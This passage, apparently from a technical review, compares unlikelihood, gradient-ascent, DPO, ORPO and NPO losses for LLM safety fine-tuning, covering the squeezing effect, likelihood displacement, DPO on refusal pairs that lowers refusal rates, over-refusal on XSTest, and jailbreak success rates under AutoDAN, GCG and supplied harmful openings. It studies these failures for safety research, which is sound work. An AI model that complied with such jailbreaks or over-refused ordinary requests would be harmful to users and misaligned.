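If each token has a probability of .5, a 50-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so the whole-response penalty has practically no effect. Normalizing for length means replacing P with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here .5. The penalty then has the same effect as token-level penalties averaged over the response. If the token probabilities vary, the normalized penalty pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, as gradient ascent does, while token unlikelihood pushes hardest on the most likely ones. Lu and colleagues' formula doesn't normalize for length, yet they found that it reduced harmful responses, so their code probably includes the normalization.

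The unlikelihood push is proportional to p, so it works best on bad responses the model is already inclined to give. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled incorrect solutions from an instruction-tuned version of the model, then penalized the 50,000 to which the original model gave the highest probability per token. They kept the penalty weight small, warning that a large one makes gradients vanish or explode.

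The penalty was meant to move probability from confident errors to other lines of reasoning, but it did not improve single-attempt accuracy. After fine-tuning, the smaller model averaged 25.6% across six mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 26.2% without it, and the larger model averaged 37.0% with it and 38.8% without it. This is only indirect evidence about harmful responses, but it shows that a penalty can target the right examples and still move probability to responses that are no better.

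Some researchers think the unlikelihood penalty pushes too hard on likely tokens. *Negative Self-Distillation* replaces it with a version that weakens at high probabilities, and applies it only to tokens that become more likely when the model is told to reason badly. In Tuan and Wang's analysis, the strength of the ExMATE penalty's push is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A weaker push on confident predictions makes sudden changes less likely, but it also slows training on the harmful answers the model is most likely to give.

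### Where the probability goes later in a response

After the first word that differs, the good and bad responses have different preceding text. In the bad response's context, the SFT term no longer has a good token as a target, so only the penalty applies. It lowers the bad token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to its own current probability.

Suppose the bad response begins "Sure, mix", and after "Sure," the model gives .60 to "mix", .30 to "combine" and .02 to "but", which might introduce a warning. The remaining .08 is spread thinly over many words. One step of the unlikelihood penalty, again with a step size of one, changes the probabilities like this:

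| Word after "Sure," | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "mix" (penalized) | .60 | .37 |
| "combine" | .30 | .52 |
| "but" | .02 | .023 |

The combined probability of the two dangerous words has fallen only from .90 to .89. Most of the probability that "mix" lost went to its synonym, because the synonym was already the most likely alternative. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of an error mainly raises that of the model's dominant alternative and adds very little to that of unlikely but valid ones.

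This may matter little in ordinary use, because a model that has learned not to begin with "Sure" rarely generates the words that would follow it, but it does matter if someone supplies that opening for the model.

### The squeezing effect

Gradient ascent has a worse version of this problem, because it keeps making large updates after the bad token has almost disappeared. At a later stage of the example, "mix" is down to .0001, "combine" is at .80, "but" is at .15, and nearly all of the rest is on one other word. Another step of gradient ascent on "mix" raises "combine" to .89 and lowers "but" to .09. The warning has become less likely, although the training targeted only "mix". The same step with the unlikelihood penalty is about ten thousand times smaller and changes almost nothing.

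This happens because gradient ascent raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. When the bad token's probability is negligible, a small step raises another token's probability only if that probability exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum is .665 here, so only "combine" gains. The most likely token's probability is never below the sum, and in a sharply peaked distribution it is usually the only one above it.

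Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple softmax classifier, gradient ascent always lowers the probability of the penalized class and raises that of the most likely other class. The remaining classes all gain equally if the starting distribution is flat, and all lose if it is very peaked. The effect is strongest when the penalized class was already unlikely.

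They illustrated this with a 50-class classifier. When they penalized the most likely class, its probability went to a few other likely classes and the rest barely changed. When they penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the most likely class gained and all the others lost, including some that had been fairly likely. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these cases without a language model, which supports the view that the softmax causes the pattern, not anything particular to language.

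The squeezing comes from uneven rises in the scores of tokens other than the penalized one. *SPS* (2026) offers a shorter derivation that lowers only the penalized token's score. This cannot explain the squeezing, because every other token's probability would then rise by the same percentage.

Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 5,000 response pairs. At each position in the good response, they recorded the probability of the most likely token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while the probabilities of the other kinds of response they tracked fell. This fits the prediction, since the lost probability went to tokens that were already the most likely. But the probability of the most likely token also rises for other reasons, so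 this measurement alone doesn't show that squeezing was the cause.

Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the supposed cause. They first ran SFT on both the good and the bad responses, so that the bad ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. This should weaken squeezing, and the probability of the top choices did rise more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of the ordinary SFT-then-DPO model in 69% of comparisons, and Claude in 60%. The drawback for safety training is that the first stage teaches the model to give harmful responses.

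In contrastive fine-tuning, the unlikelihood penalty largely avoids the most severe form of squeezing because its push fades as the bad token becomes less likely, though it still favors likely alternatives while that token has substantial probability. Gradient ascent lacks this protection. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many gradient ascent methods reverse the direction of ordinary training and lack its established guarantees of convergence. Adding an SFT term to gradient ascent can help at positions where the two responses have the same preceding text. With equal weights, the SFT and gradient ascent terms cancel exactly there for every token except the good and the bad one, so squeezing cannot occur. Once the texts diverge, the two terms act on different scores.

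### Shared parameters

These calculations assume that training can directly set the scores at one position. Training actually changes the model's weights, which produce the scores for every prompt and position, so an update for one prompt also affects others.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose the model's last layer calculates the score of token i as the product of two lists of numbers, w_i for the token and h for the preceding text, and that training changes only the w_i. If G_i is the gradient at token i in the training example u, and η is the step size, the score of the same token in another context o changes by

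$$\Delta z_i(o) = -\eta\,G_i\,(h_u \cdot h_o)$$

The other context receives the same set of changes, scaled by how similar its representation is to that of the training example.

Suppose a harmless request resembles the harmful one in the first example, so that half of each score change carries over to it. Suppose also that the model begins its reply to the harmless request with "Sure" with probability .70, "Here" .25, "No" .03 and "I" .02, and that "No" and "I" both open refusals. One step of SFT on the *harmful* request raises the probability of refusing the harmless one from .05 to .08. With the penalty, it rises to .10 instead. On these assumptions, the penalty increases over-refusal because it enlarges the whole update, half of which carries over to the harmless request.

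Ren and Sutherland's general formula has the same structure, with the change in a prediction split into three factors. The first depends on the model's current probabilities, the second measures how strongly the two contexts are linked through the weights, and the third depends on the loss. The derivations above cover the first and third. The second depends on the whole network, and researchers have to measure it or make assumptions about it. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and report experiments that support this.

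The similarity inside the model matters here, and it may not match similarity in meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that training on any one ChatGPT response strongly affected other ChatGPT responses, however different their meanings. They suggest the model was responding to a shared style. If the same holds for harmful text, a penalty on a fluent harmful answer could spread to a fluent safe one and miss a harmful answer in a different style.

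*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, but only to the first token of a response, because the calculation for whole responses is much more complicated. Even for one token, the full calculation needs too much memory, so the paper uses an approximation. For a complete response from a large model, it is easier to train the model and measure how the probabilities change.

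## Measurements of good and bad response probabilities during training

Studies that record response probabilities during training support the complaint that SFT can make bad responses more likely even when the training data contains only good ones. They also show that training against bad responses can make good ones less likely, especially when the model represents the two similarly.

### SFT on preferred responses only

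In a pilot study reported in *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language model, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, before proposing their own loss. They trained only on the preferred responses but also recorded the log-probability of the rejected ones in each batch. The log-probabilities of both kinds of response rose together and stayed close, and rejected responses were sometimes more probable than preferred ones.

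The researchers attribute this rise to the SFT loss having no penalty for tokens other than the correct one. This explanation is incomplete, because the softmax already lowers the scores of all other tokens at the position being trained. The rise has to come from what the two responses have in common. Where they have the same words after the same preceding text, as in the opening of the bleach example, training directly raises the probability of both. Both are also written as chatbot replies. OPT-350M learned from general text and had to learn this format, which makes the rejected responses more likely too. The two responses also share a topic and use its vocabulary in similar contexts, so an update for one carries over to the other through the model's shared weights.

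The average log-probability of a rejected response can also rise while the tokens that carry the bad content become less likely. For example, if a rejected response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of .30, and SFT raises 90 ordinary tokens to .40 but lowers the ten that carry the bad content to .10, the average rises from −1.20 to −1.05. The pilot study therefore doesn't show that the objectionable parts became more likely. A rejected response in HH-RLHF is also only the worse of two, and need not be harmful. A refusal and a harmful answer have much less wording in common than two such responses do.

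*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that a model's confidence in a given kind of response can change direction during SFT, so an early rise may not last. The change comes at different times for different kinds of response.

### Adding the odds-ratio term

Hong and colleagues' own method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two responses. If P is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, its odds are P/(1 − P), so a P of .75 gives odds of 3. Writing o_g and o_b for the odds of the good and bad responses, the loss is

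$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{o_b}{o_g}\right)$$

ORPO's added term is small when the good response has much higher odds than the bad one. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no frozen copy of the model for comparison.

This term is closely related to the unlikelihood penalty. Differentiating it with respect to the bad response's average log-probability gives

$$\frac{o_b(1+o_b)}{o_g+o_b}$$

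For a length-normalized unlikelihood penalty on the whole response, the same derivative is o_b. The two derivatives are equal when the good response's P is .5. ORPO pushes the bad response down harder than the penalty does when the good response's P is below .5, and less hard when it is above .5. ORPO also pushes the good response up more than the SFT term alone would. Measurements of ORPO are therefore more relevant to contrastive fine-tuning than those of most preference optimization methods.

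On the model and data of the pilot study, with λ = 1, the rejected responses became less likely, while the preferred ones rose about as much as under SFT alone. This is the result that advocates of a penalty hope for. It did not hold at the same weight for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 had scored:

| Penalty weight λ | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
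|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More likely | No fall |
| 0.5 | More likely | Less likely |
| 1.0 | Less likely | Less likely, by more |

The best weight thus depends on the model and the data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills, the Mistral model trained with λ = 1 did worse than the one trained with λ = 0.1 at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at humanities and role-play.

Hong and colleagues reported their best results with Mistral models trained at a weight of only 0.1. At that weight the rejected responses did not become less likely, so the models' good scores on general benchmarks do not depend on making those responses less likely than they were before training. A separate reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than SFT's in 78 to 84% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. But the SFT models were trained for one pass through the data and the ORPO models for up to ten, with the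 best checkpoint kept, so longer training may explain part of this advantage.

The researchers chose an odds ratio because a probability ratio suppresses the bad response too strongly. If the good response has a probability of .75, an odds ratio of nine requires the bad response to have a probability of .25, while a probability ratio of nine requires .083. In their experiment, training with the probability ratio quickly pushed the average log-probability of bad responses below −4, which corresponds to a typical token probability under .02. With the odds ratio, the average fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit.

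### When both probabilities fall

The Mistral result at λ = 1 is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the gap between two responses' log-probabilities widens while both responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied it in DPO and similar methods, whose losses depend only on that gap. Suppose the good response falls from .10 to .05 and the bad one from .10 to .005. The loss has fallen because the good response is now ten times as likely as the bad one, but .145 of the probability has moved to other responses.

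*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that training tends to widen the gap between the probabilities of good and bad responses by lowering the bad one, because the logarithm changes fastest at low probabilities. It also confirms that probability moves to responses outside the training data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) measured average log-probabilities over 500 programming examples. DPO made the preferred response, the rejected response and variants of each less likely, and the rejected response and its variants fell the most. This supports part of the claim for penalties, since suppression spread to answers similar to the bad one, but it also spread to good answers. A wide gap alone is therefore poor evidence of success, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* also warns.

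Razin and colleagues studied a simplified setting in which each prompt contained a statement and the model said in one token whether it agreed. They first ran SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
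|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | .85 → .01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | .65 → .44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | .98 → .39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | .99 → .03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

In the last row, the displacement is large but harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, where the preferred and rejected words were similar, some of the probability moved to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

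This happens because of how DPO changes the hidden embedding, the vector that represents the preceding text. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden embedding and the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction removes whatever the two tokens' vectors have in common, which may be most of their meaning.

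For example, suppose each token had only two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how mild. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). A step of size one in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" gains relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. This differs from the rise of near-synonyms, which gain because they are the most likely alternatives to a penalized word.

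Training also changes the tokens' own lists, and this change raises the probability of "No" and lowers that of "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-token setting, the preferred token cannot lose probability if only these lists change. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect with the hidden embedding held fixed, so Razin and colleagues conclude that the effect cannot fully explain likelihood displacement.

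### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from this, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_g is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the good response, and H_b the same sum for the bad one, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_g \cdot H_b - \lVert H_g \rVert^2$$

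The first term is large when the model represents the two responses similarly, so that lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. The second measures how strongly training on the good response reinforces it. A high score therefore predicts a fall in the good response's probability. The full derivation gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. The score uses the same coefficient for every pair, because most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets the researchers checked.

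To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, then ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the log-probability of preferred responses for every model. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely.

Displacement depended on how the model represented the text, not on how similar the wording of the two responses was. When the researchers ranked pairs by edit distance (the amount of editing needed to turn one response into the other), the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset.

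Response length also affects the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a good response of 10 tokens and a bad one of 20 would score 10 × 20 − 10², or 100. Swapping their lengths would give −200. Real hidden embeddings differ, but pairs with long bad responses still tended to score high. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected version of the score to choose training data for safety.

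### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and if both responses had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, purely to make it refuse. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

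For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favor of another that was only slightly better. As in the "No" and "Never" problem, this moved probability from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced refusal rates, as did training only on pairs with no refusals.

When trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, the models instead refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Most pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers had higher scores than pairs with one of each. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss without removing any data also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

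### Losses that keep an SFT term

Razin and colleagues show that an SFT term always pushes the good response's probability up, and so counteracts displacement. The same reasoning applies to contrastive fine-tuning on one response pair. Let G be the gradient of the good response's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and U the sum of the corresponding gradients for the bad response's tokens, each multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. For small steps, the good response's log-probability changes at the rate

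$$\lVert G \rVert^2 - \lambda\, G \cdot U$$

The good response becomes less likely only when the second term is larger than the first. This requires a large penalty weight or a strong overlap between the two responses.

The unlikelihood penalty also shrinks as the bad tokens become unlikely, whereas DPO weights the gradients of the good and bad responses equally, however unlikely the bad response already is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* attributes the harm to the late stage of training, when the bad response is already unlikely, and treats bad responses as useful before then. In the "No" and "Never" experiment, SFT on "No" would probably have left "Never" with little probability, so the unlikelihood penalty would have had almost no effect.

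This protection is weaker when the bad response is likely. A refusal the model has just written contains many probable tokens, and the unlikelihood penalty affects those most. Contrastive fine-tuning on pairs of refusals might therefore reduce refusals, although the SFT term would counteract this. The probability of preferred responses fell under ORPO at λ = 1, which confirms that displacement can occur even with an SFT term. Razin and colleagues did not test ORPO or losses with an unlikelihood penalty.

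The danger is smaller in ordinary safety training because it usually pairs a refusal with a harmful answer, and such pairs tended to have low scores. It is greater when a safe answer and a dangerous one discuss the same subject in the same manner. An opening shared by both answers cancels out of the gap in DPO, but in contrastive fine-tuning it adds to the difficulty unless training skips it, as Xu and colleagues do.

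### Penalizing only the faulty tokens

Skipping the shared opening still leaves the penalty on harmless words later in the response. *Reasons to Reject?* tries to find the faulty tokens themselves. Its method, Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), uses written critiques of bad responses. The model processes the same bad response twice, once with the real critique in the prompt and once with false praise. A token counts as faulty if

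$$p(y_t \mid x, \text{critique}, y_{<t}) > k \, p(y_t \mid x, \text{praise}, y_{<t})$$

where k is a threshold that the researchers set. The idea is that a critique makes the error it describes more predictable.

Suppose the bad response is "Store bleach and ammonia together" and the critique warns that storing them side by side produces toxic gas. The critique might raise the probability of "together" from .2 to .6 while hardly changing that of "Store". With k = 1.5, the method would mark only "together".

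Training then applies an unlikelihood penalty to the marked tokens, with more weight on those that the critique makes most likely, and the SFT loss to the rest of the bad response. In the bleach example, this would raise the probability of the words that the good and bad responses share, instead of pushing it in both directions. The loss also trains the model on any good responses in the data, and on writing the bad response when the prompt contains the critique. This last part could be risky for safety training, since it teaches the model to write harmful text under some conditions.

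The main experiment used only 1,317 examples with critiques. In the table, AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons with an older OpenAI model that the trained model won, as judged by GPT-4. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The SFT and DPO rows use improved responses that the model wrote after seeing the critiques.

| Training | LLaMA2-13b, AlpacaEval | LLaMA2-13b, TruthfulQA | LLaMA2-chat-13b, AlpacaEval | LLaMA2-chat-13b, TruthfulQA |
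|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 36.28 | 81.09 | 45.44 |
| SFT on improved responses | 4.01 | 37.03 | 79.31 | 45.65 |
| DPO, improved over original | 3.11 | 41.84 | 83.22 | 51.51 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 49.33 | 90.73 | 52.58 |

The large gap for LLaMA2-13b is weak evidence about the loss functions, because a model without instruction training is bad at improving its own responses. The chat model gives a fairer comparison, and CUT beat DPO there by only about one point on TruthfulQA. For the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CUT improved both scores by less than half a point.

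A variant of CUT that penalized every token of the bad responses, instead of only the marked ones, failed to converge and scored zero on instruction following and summarization. This supports the concern about penalizing ordinary words, but Li and colleagues penalized every token of contradictory replies without this problem. The CUT variant was also trained to produce the same responses when the prompt contained a critique, which may have made the conflict worse.

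Removing the part of the loss that separates faulty tokens from the rest lowered the chat model's TruthfulQA score from 52.58 to 39.01, below its score before training. *Reasons to Reject?* credits the unlikelihood penalty with preventing this drop, but the removed part also contained the SFT loss on acceptable tokens, so the test does not isolate the penalty's effect.

CUT also beat DPO on AlpacaEval, by 37.54 points with one model and 23.04 with another, when both methods used responses to the same 1,000 instructions. But CUT had new critiques written by GPT-4, while DPO had only scores, so the result shows the value of knowing what is wrong with a response more than that of a particular loss. All these tests concern general ability, truthfulness or summarization, so they don't show whether critiques can locate harm as well as they locate factual errors.

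### SFT, unlikelihood and DPO on negated questions

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* compares the methods on a task where the bad answer closely resembles acceptable ones. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", models often answer "Madrid" instead of naming another city, such as "Paris". The answer to avoid depends on a single word in the question, since "Madrid" is correct without "not".

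The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3-12B-IT on 14,951 pairs of plain and negated questions from PopQA, a benchmark of factual questions. SFT trained the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind. Unlikelihood training only penalized the original answer, and DPO trained it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. Every method also included a term that discouraged changes to the model's answers to the plain questions.

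The table shows results on held-out PopQA questions, except for the last column, which covers five other benchmarks. "Changed to the right kind", calculated from the reported rates, is the share of all tested cases in which the model gave a new answer of the correct type, such as a city. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each type.

| Training | Changed the answer | Changed to the right kind | Diversity | Changed to the right kind, other benchmarks |
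|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 58.0% | 90.9% | 45.4% |
| SFT | 96.8% | 96.8% | 8.0% | 85.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 51.6% |
| DPO | 100% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 52.2% |

Unlikelihood training almost eliminated the bad answer, but only 54% of the replacements were of the right type. It therefore produced slightly fewer suitable answers on PopQA than the untrained model. DPO did even worse, although its training data included a good answer, as would be expected if probability moved to responses that were neither the good answer nor the bad one. SFT did far better than either method on this measure.

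But SFT achieved this by learning a few stock answers. Its diversity of 8% means that about 92% of its answers of a given type were the same. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, SFT made the error more common, and the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. When the stock answer was a different one, the share rose from 53.2% to 94.8%. In the first case, SFT strengthened a response that was good for most questions but bad for the one being asked, which is the failure a penalty is supposed to prevent.

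None of the methods greatly reduced performance elsewhere. Average scores on four general benchmarks were 78.0% before training, 77.0% after SFT, 77.4% after DPO and 77.95% after unlikelihood training. Accuracy on the plain PopQA questions changed by less than one point under every method, so the models could learn to reject "Madrid" in one context and keep it in another. The added term for plain questions is probably much of the reason.

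The paper's own method avoided both problems. It amplifies the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores until another answer clearly outscores the original, then trains the model to match the amplified scores. On PopQA, this gave a new answer of the right kind in 96.4% of cases, with a diversity of 86.5%. The method needs a version of each question without "not" for comparison, and harmful requests have no obvious equivalent.

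The study did not test contrastive fine-tuning, which combines SFT with the unlikelihood penalty. The SFT term would probably restrict answers to the right type, and the penalty would discourage a favorite answer where it is wrong. Whether the combination would also restore diversity is harder to predict, because the penalty applies only to the original answer and the SFT term would still reward the stock replacements.

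## Safety comparisons with paired good and harmful responses

Xu and colleagues used safety data to run the comparison missing from the negation study. They trained one copy of LLaMA2-13B, a pretrained model without instruction training, with SFT on safe responses alone, and another on the same responses plus an unlikelihood penalty on harmful ones. SFT alone removed most of the harm, and adding the penalty made the model's answers a little less harmful. In similar experiments, models trained with a penalty range from modestly less harmful to more harmful than models trained with SFT alone.

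### A model that writes its own good and bad responses

In Xu and colleagues' method, PT-ALIGN, the model writes almost all of its own training data, with fewer than 50 human annotations. The researchers began with ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and privacy violations, from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The model divided each into about ten topics and wrote instructions on each topic that might draw out a harmful response. It followed ten examples written by another model, Gemini. A filter then removed duplicates and poor instructions.

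To get safe responses, a person wrote the beginning of a rule about behaving safely, and the model continued it into a full set of rules. The model then responded to each instruction with these rules and three worked examples in its prompt. The examples included reasoning, to make the model less likely to give the same refusal every time. The researchers repeated the process with rules that called for toxic, incorrect or low-quality responses. This produced 16,020 triples, each with an instruction, a safe response and a bad one. Training used only the triples, without the rules or the reasoning.

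Earlier experiments on repetition suggest that bad examples work best when they come from the model itself, and the unlikelihood penalty is strongest on text the model is already likely to write. Here, though, the model wrote the bad responses under rules that were absent during training. Without those rules, the model may have given these responses a much lower probability, which would weaken the penalty.

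The penalty had a weight of 0.4 and started at the first token where the two responses differ, so that any shared opening was not penalized. Training took one pass through the data, about 130 updates, and changed only a small set of parameters added to the model.

### How much the penalty added

The table compares the models on three tests. The harmfulness score rates responses the model writes. The other two tests give the model a request with two answers and check which one it chooses. One uses pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and the other is the HHH test, named for "helpful, honest, harmless".

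| Test | Untrained | SFT | SFT plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score (lower is better) | 2.21 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safer answer chosen | 45.9% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| HHH, harmless | 74.14% | 98.28% | 98.28% |
| HHH, helpful | 81.36% | 76.27% | 81.36% |

SFT lowered the harmfulness score by 1.78 points. Adding the penalty lowered it by another 0.13, a little under a third of the remaining score. That could be a useful improvement, but Xu and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

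The HHH differences are weak evidence because the test is short. The scores are consistent with 58 questions on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness, 61 on honesty and 43 on other matters. Both trained models got 57 of the 58 harmlessness questions right, so the penalty could have helped with at most one more. On helpfulness, SFT alone got 45 right and SFT with the penalty got 48, the same number as the untrained model. Even if the two trained models disagreed on only three questions, all three would favor the same model by chance one time in four.

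The penalized model answered eight more of the 221 questions correctly than the other model, but the totals don't show how many questions the two disagreed on. If they disagreed on only eight, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. If they disagreed on 32 and the penalized model was right on 20 of them, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Xu and colleagues also tried other penalty weights. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of correct answers. For weights of 0.7 and 1.0, the sums of these numbers differ by one or two from its overall scores.

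| Training | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 57 | 45 | 45 | 37 | 184 |
| Weight 0.1 | 56 | 46 | 45 | 38 | 185 |
| Weight 0.4 | 57 | 48 | 47 | 40 | 192 |
| Weight 0.7 | 56 | 46 | 46 | 37 | 185 |
| Weight 1.0 | 55 | 45 | 44 | 37 | 181 |
| Weight 0.4, shared opening also penalized | 56 | 46 | 44 | 37 | 183 |

Only one weight gives a clear benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that 0.4 is about right, but they chose it using the same questions on which they then compare it with SFT, so picking the luckiest of several runs would produce the same pattern.

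The result in the last row is similarly doubtful. Penalizing the shared opening as well lowered the total by nine questions, which seems to support the rule about the first difference. But Xu and colleagues print an example pair in which the refusal and the harmful answer differ from the first word, so the rule changes nothing for that pair. If most pairs are like this, a good deal of the nine-question drop is probably chance variation. However, three runs on another model, Alpaca-13B, with different seed examples got totals of 188, 188 and 186, which suggests that the variation is small. Two of those runs have identical scores in every category but different overall scores in the paper, so at least one figure there is wrong.

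If the gain in helpfulness is real, the choice of bad examples may explain it. These examples included incorrect and low-quality responses as well as dangerous ones, so the penalty may have discouraged unhelpful answers too. Xu and colleagues also cite a training loss that fell faster and further with the penalty, but the two losses are not directly comparable because they contain different terms.

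### Weak baselines and easy pairs

Xu and colleagues also trained models on the same data with DPO and with KTO, a preference optimization method that uses responses labeled individually as good or bad. The harmfulness score was 1.12 for DPO and 0.44 for KTO, so neither did better than SFT. But they describe all these models as based on LLaMA2-13B and mention no SFT stage before DPO or KTO. Developers normally run DPO after SFT, because DPO does not directly teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore probably unfair to DPO, and is weak evidence of how a penalty compares with preference optimization as developers normally use it.

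Under AutoDAN, an automated search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, the attack success rate was 29.37% for the untrained model, 5.06% for Meta's own chat version and 0.51% for PT-ALIGN. There is no result for SFT alone, the most important comparison, so the penalty may have contributed much of this improvement or none of it. The seven other models that Xu and colleagues trained also have no SFT-only result on this test.

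The experiment also gives little support to the claim that penalties help with bad answers that resemble good ones. Xu and colleagues deliberately made the safe and harmful responses very different. Using a separate language model, they measured an average distance in meaning of 0.38 between the responses in their own pairs and 0.28 in pairs from a preference dataset. They note that preference pairs often differ only slightly in harmfulness. On the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the penalized model chose the safer answer 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing and less than one percentage point better than SFT.

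### A bounded penalty on newer models

The study closest to a replication, *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), uses a different penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on refusals, with and without a penalty on harmful responses to the same requests. They generated the harmful responses with a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply with such requests, and checked the pairs by hand. Because both versions also trained on ordinary instructions and on examples in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful response, the comparison isolates the penalty better than most.

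Their penalty is negative preference optimization (NPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. If r is the harmful response's current probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy, the push on its log-probability is

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

where β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start r is 1 and the push is 1. It fades as the response becomes less likely, and for long responses it fades quickly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less likely, r is about 0.006 and the push has already dropped to 0.14. This makes the penalty gentle, but it may also limit how much the penalty can add.

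The table gives attack success rates on four tests, followed by the share of requests refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT plus penalty | Gemma, untrained | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, SFT plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | .521 | .511 | .489 | .554 | .505 | .525 |
| Harmful opening supplied | .547 | .071 | .055 | .346 | .010 | .009 |
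| GCG, an automated attack | .307 | .143 | .093 | .190 | .156 | .106 |
| AutoDAN | .198 | .136 | .095 | .098 | .020 | .015 |
| Refusals on XSTest | .409 | .396 | .407 | .422 | .400 | .407 |

The penalty reduced the attack success rate in seven of the eight comparisons. Averaged over the four attacks, Llama's rate fell from .393 to .215 with SFT and to .183 with the penalty. Gemma's fell from .297 to .173 with SFT and to .164 with the penalty. As in PT-ALIGN, SFT accounted for most of the reduction. The penalty's clearest additional gains were against the automated attacks, where it lowered the rate by roughly a third in three of the four cases. Over-refusal rose by about one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be real.

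Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that gives more weight to important words in the refusal, such as "cannot", and less to ordinary ones. This version reduced attack success further in six of the eight cases, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest to .440 for both models. They suspect that the weighting helps because safe and harmful responses share many ordinary words, so raising the probability of these words in safe responses interferes with lowering it in harmful ones. The same conflict follows from the gradients, although this experiment does not test that explanation separately.

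### When the penalty made the model worse

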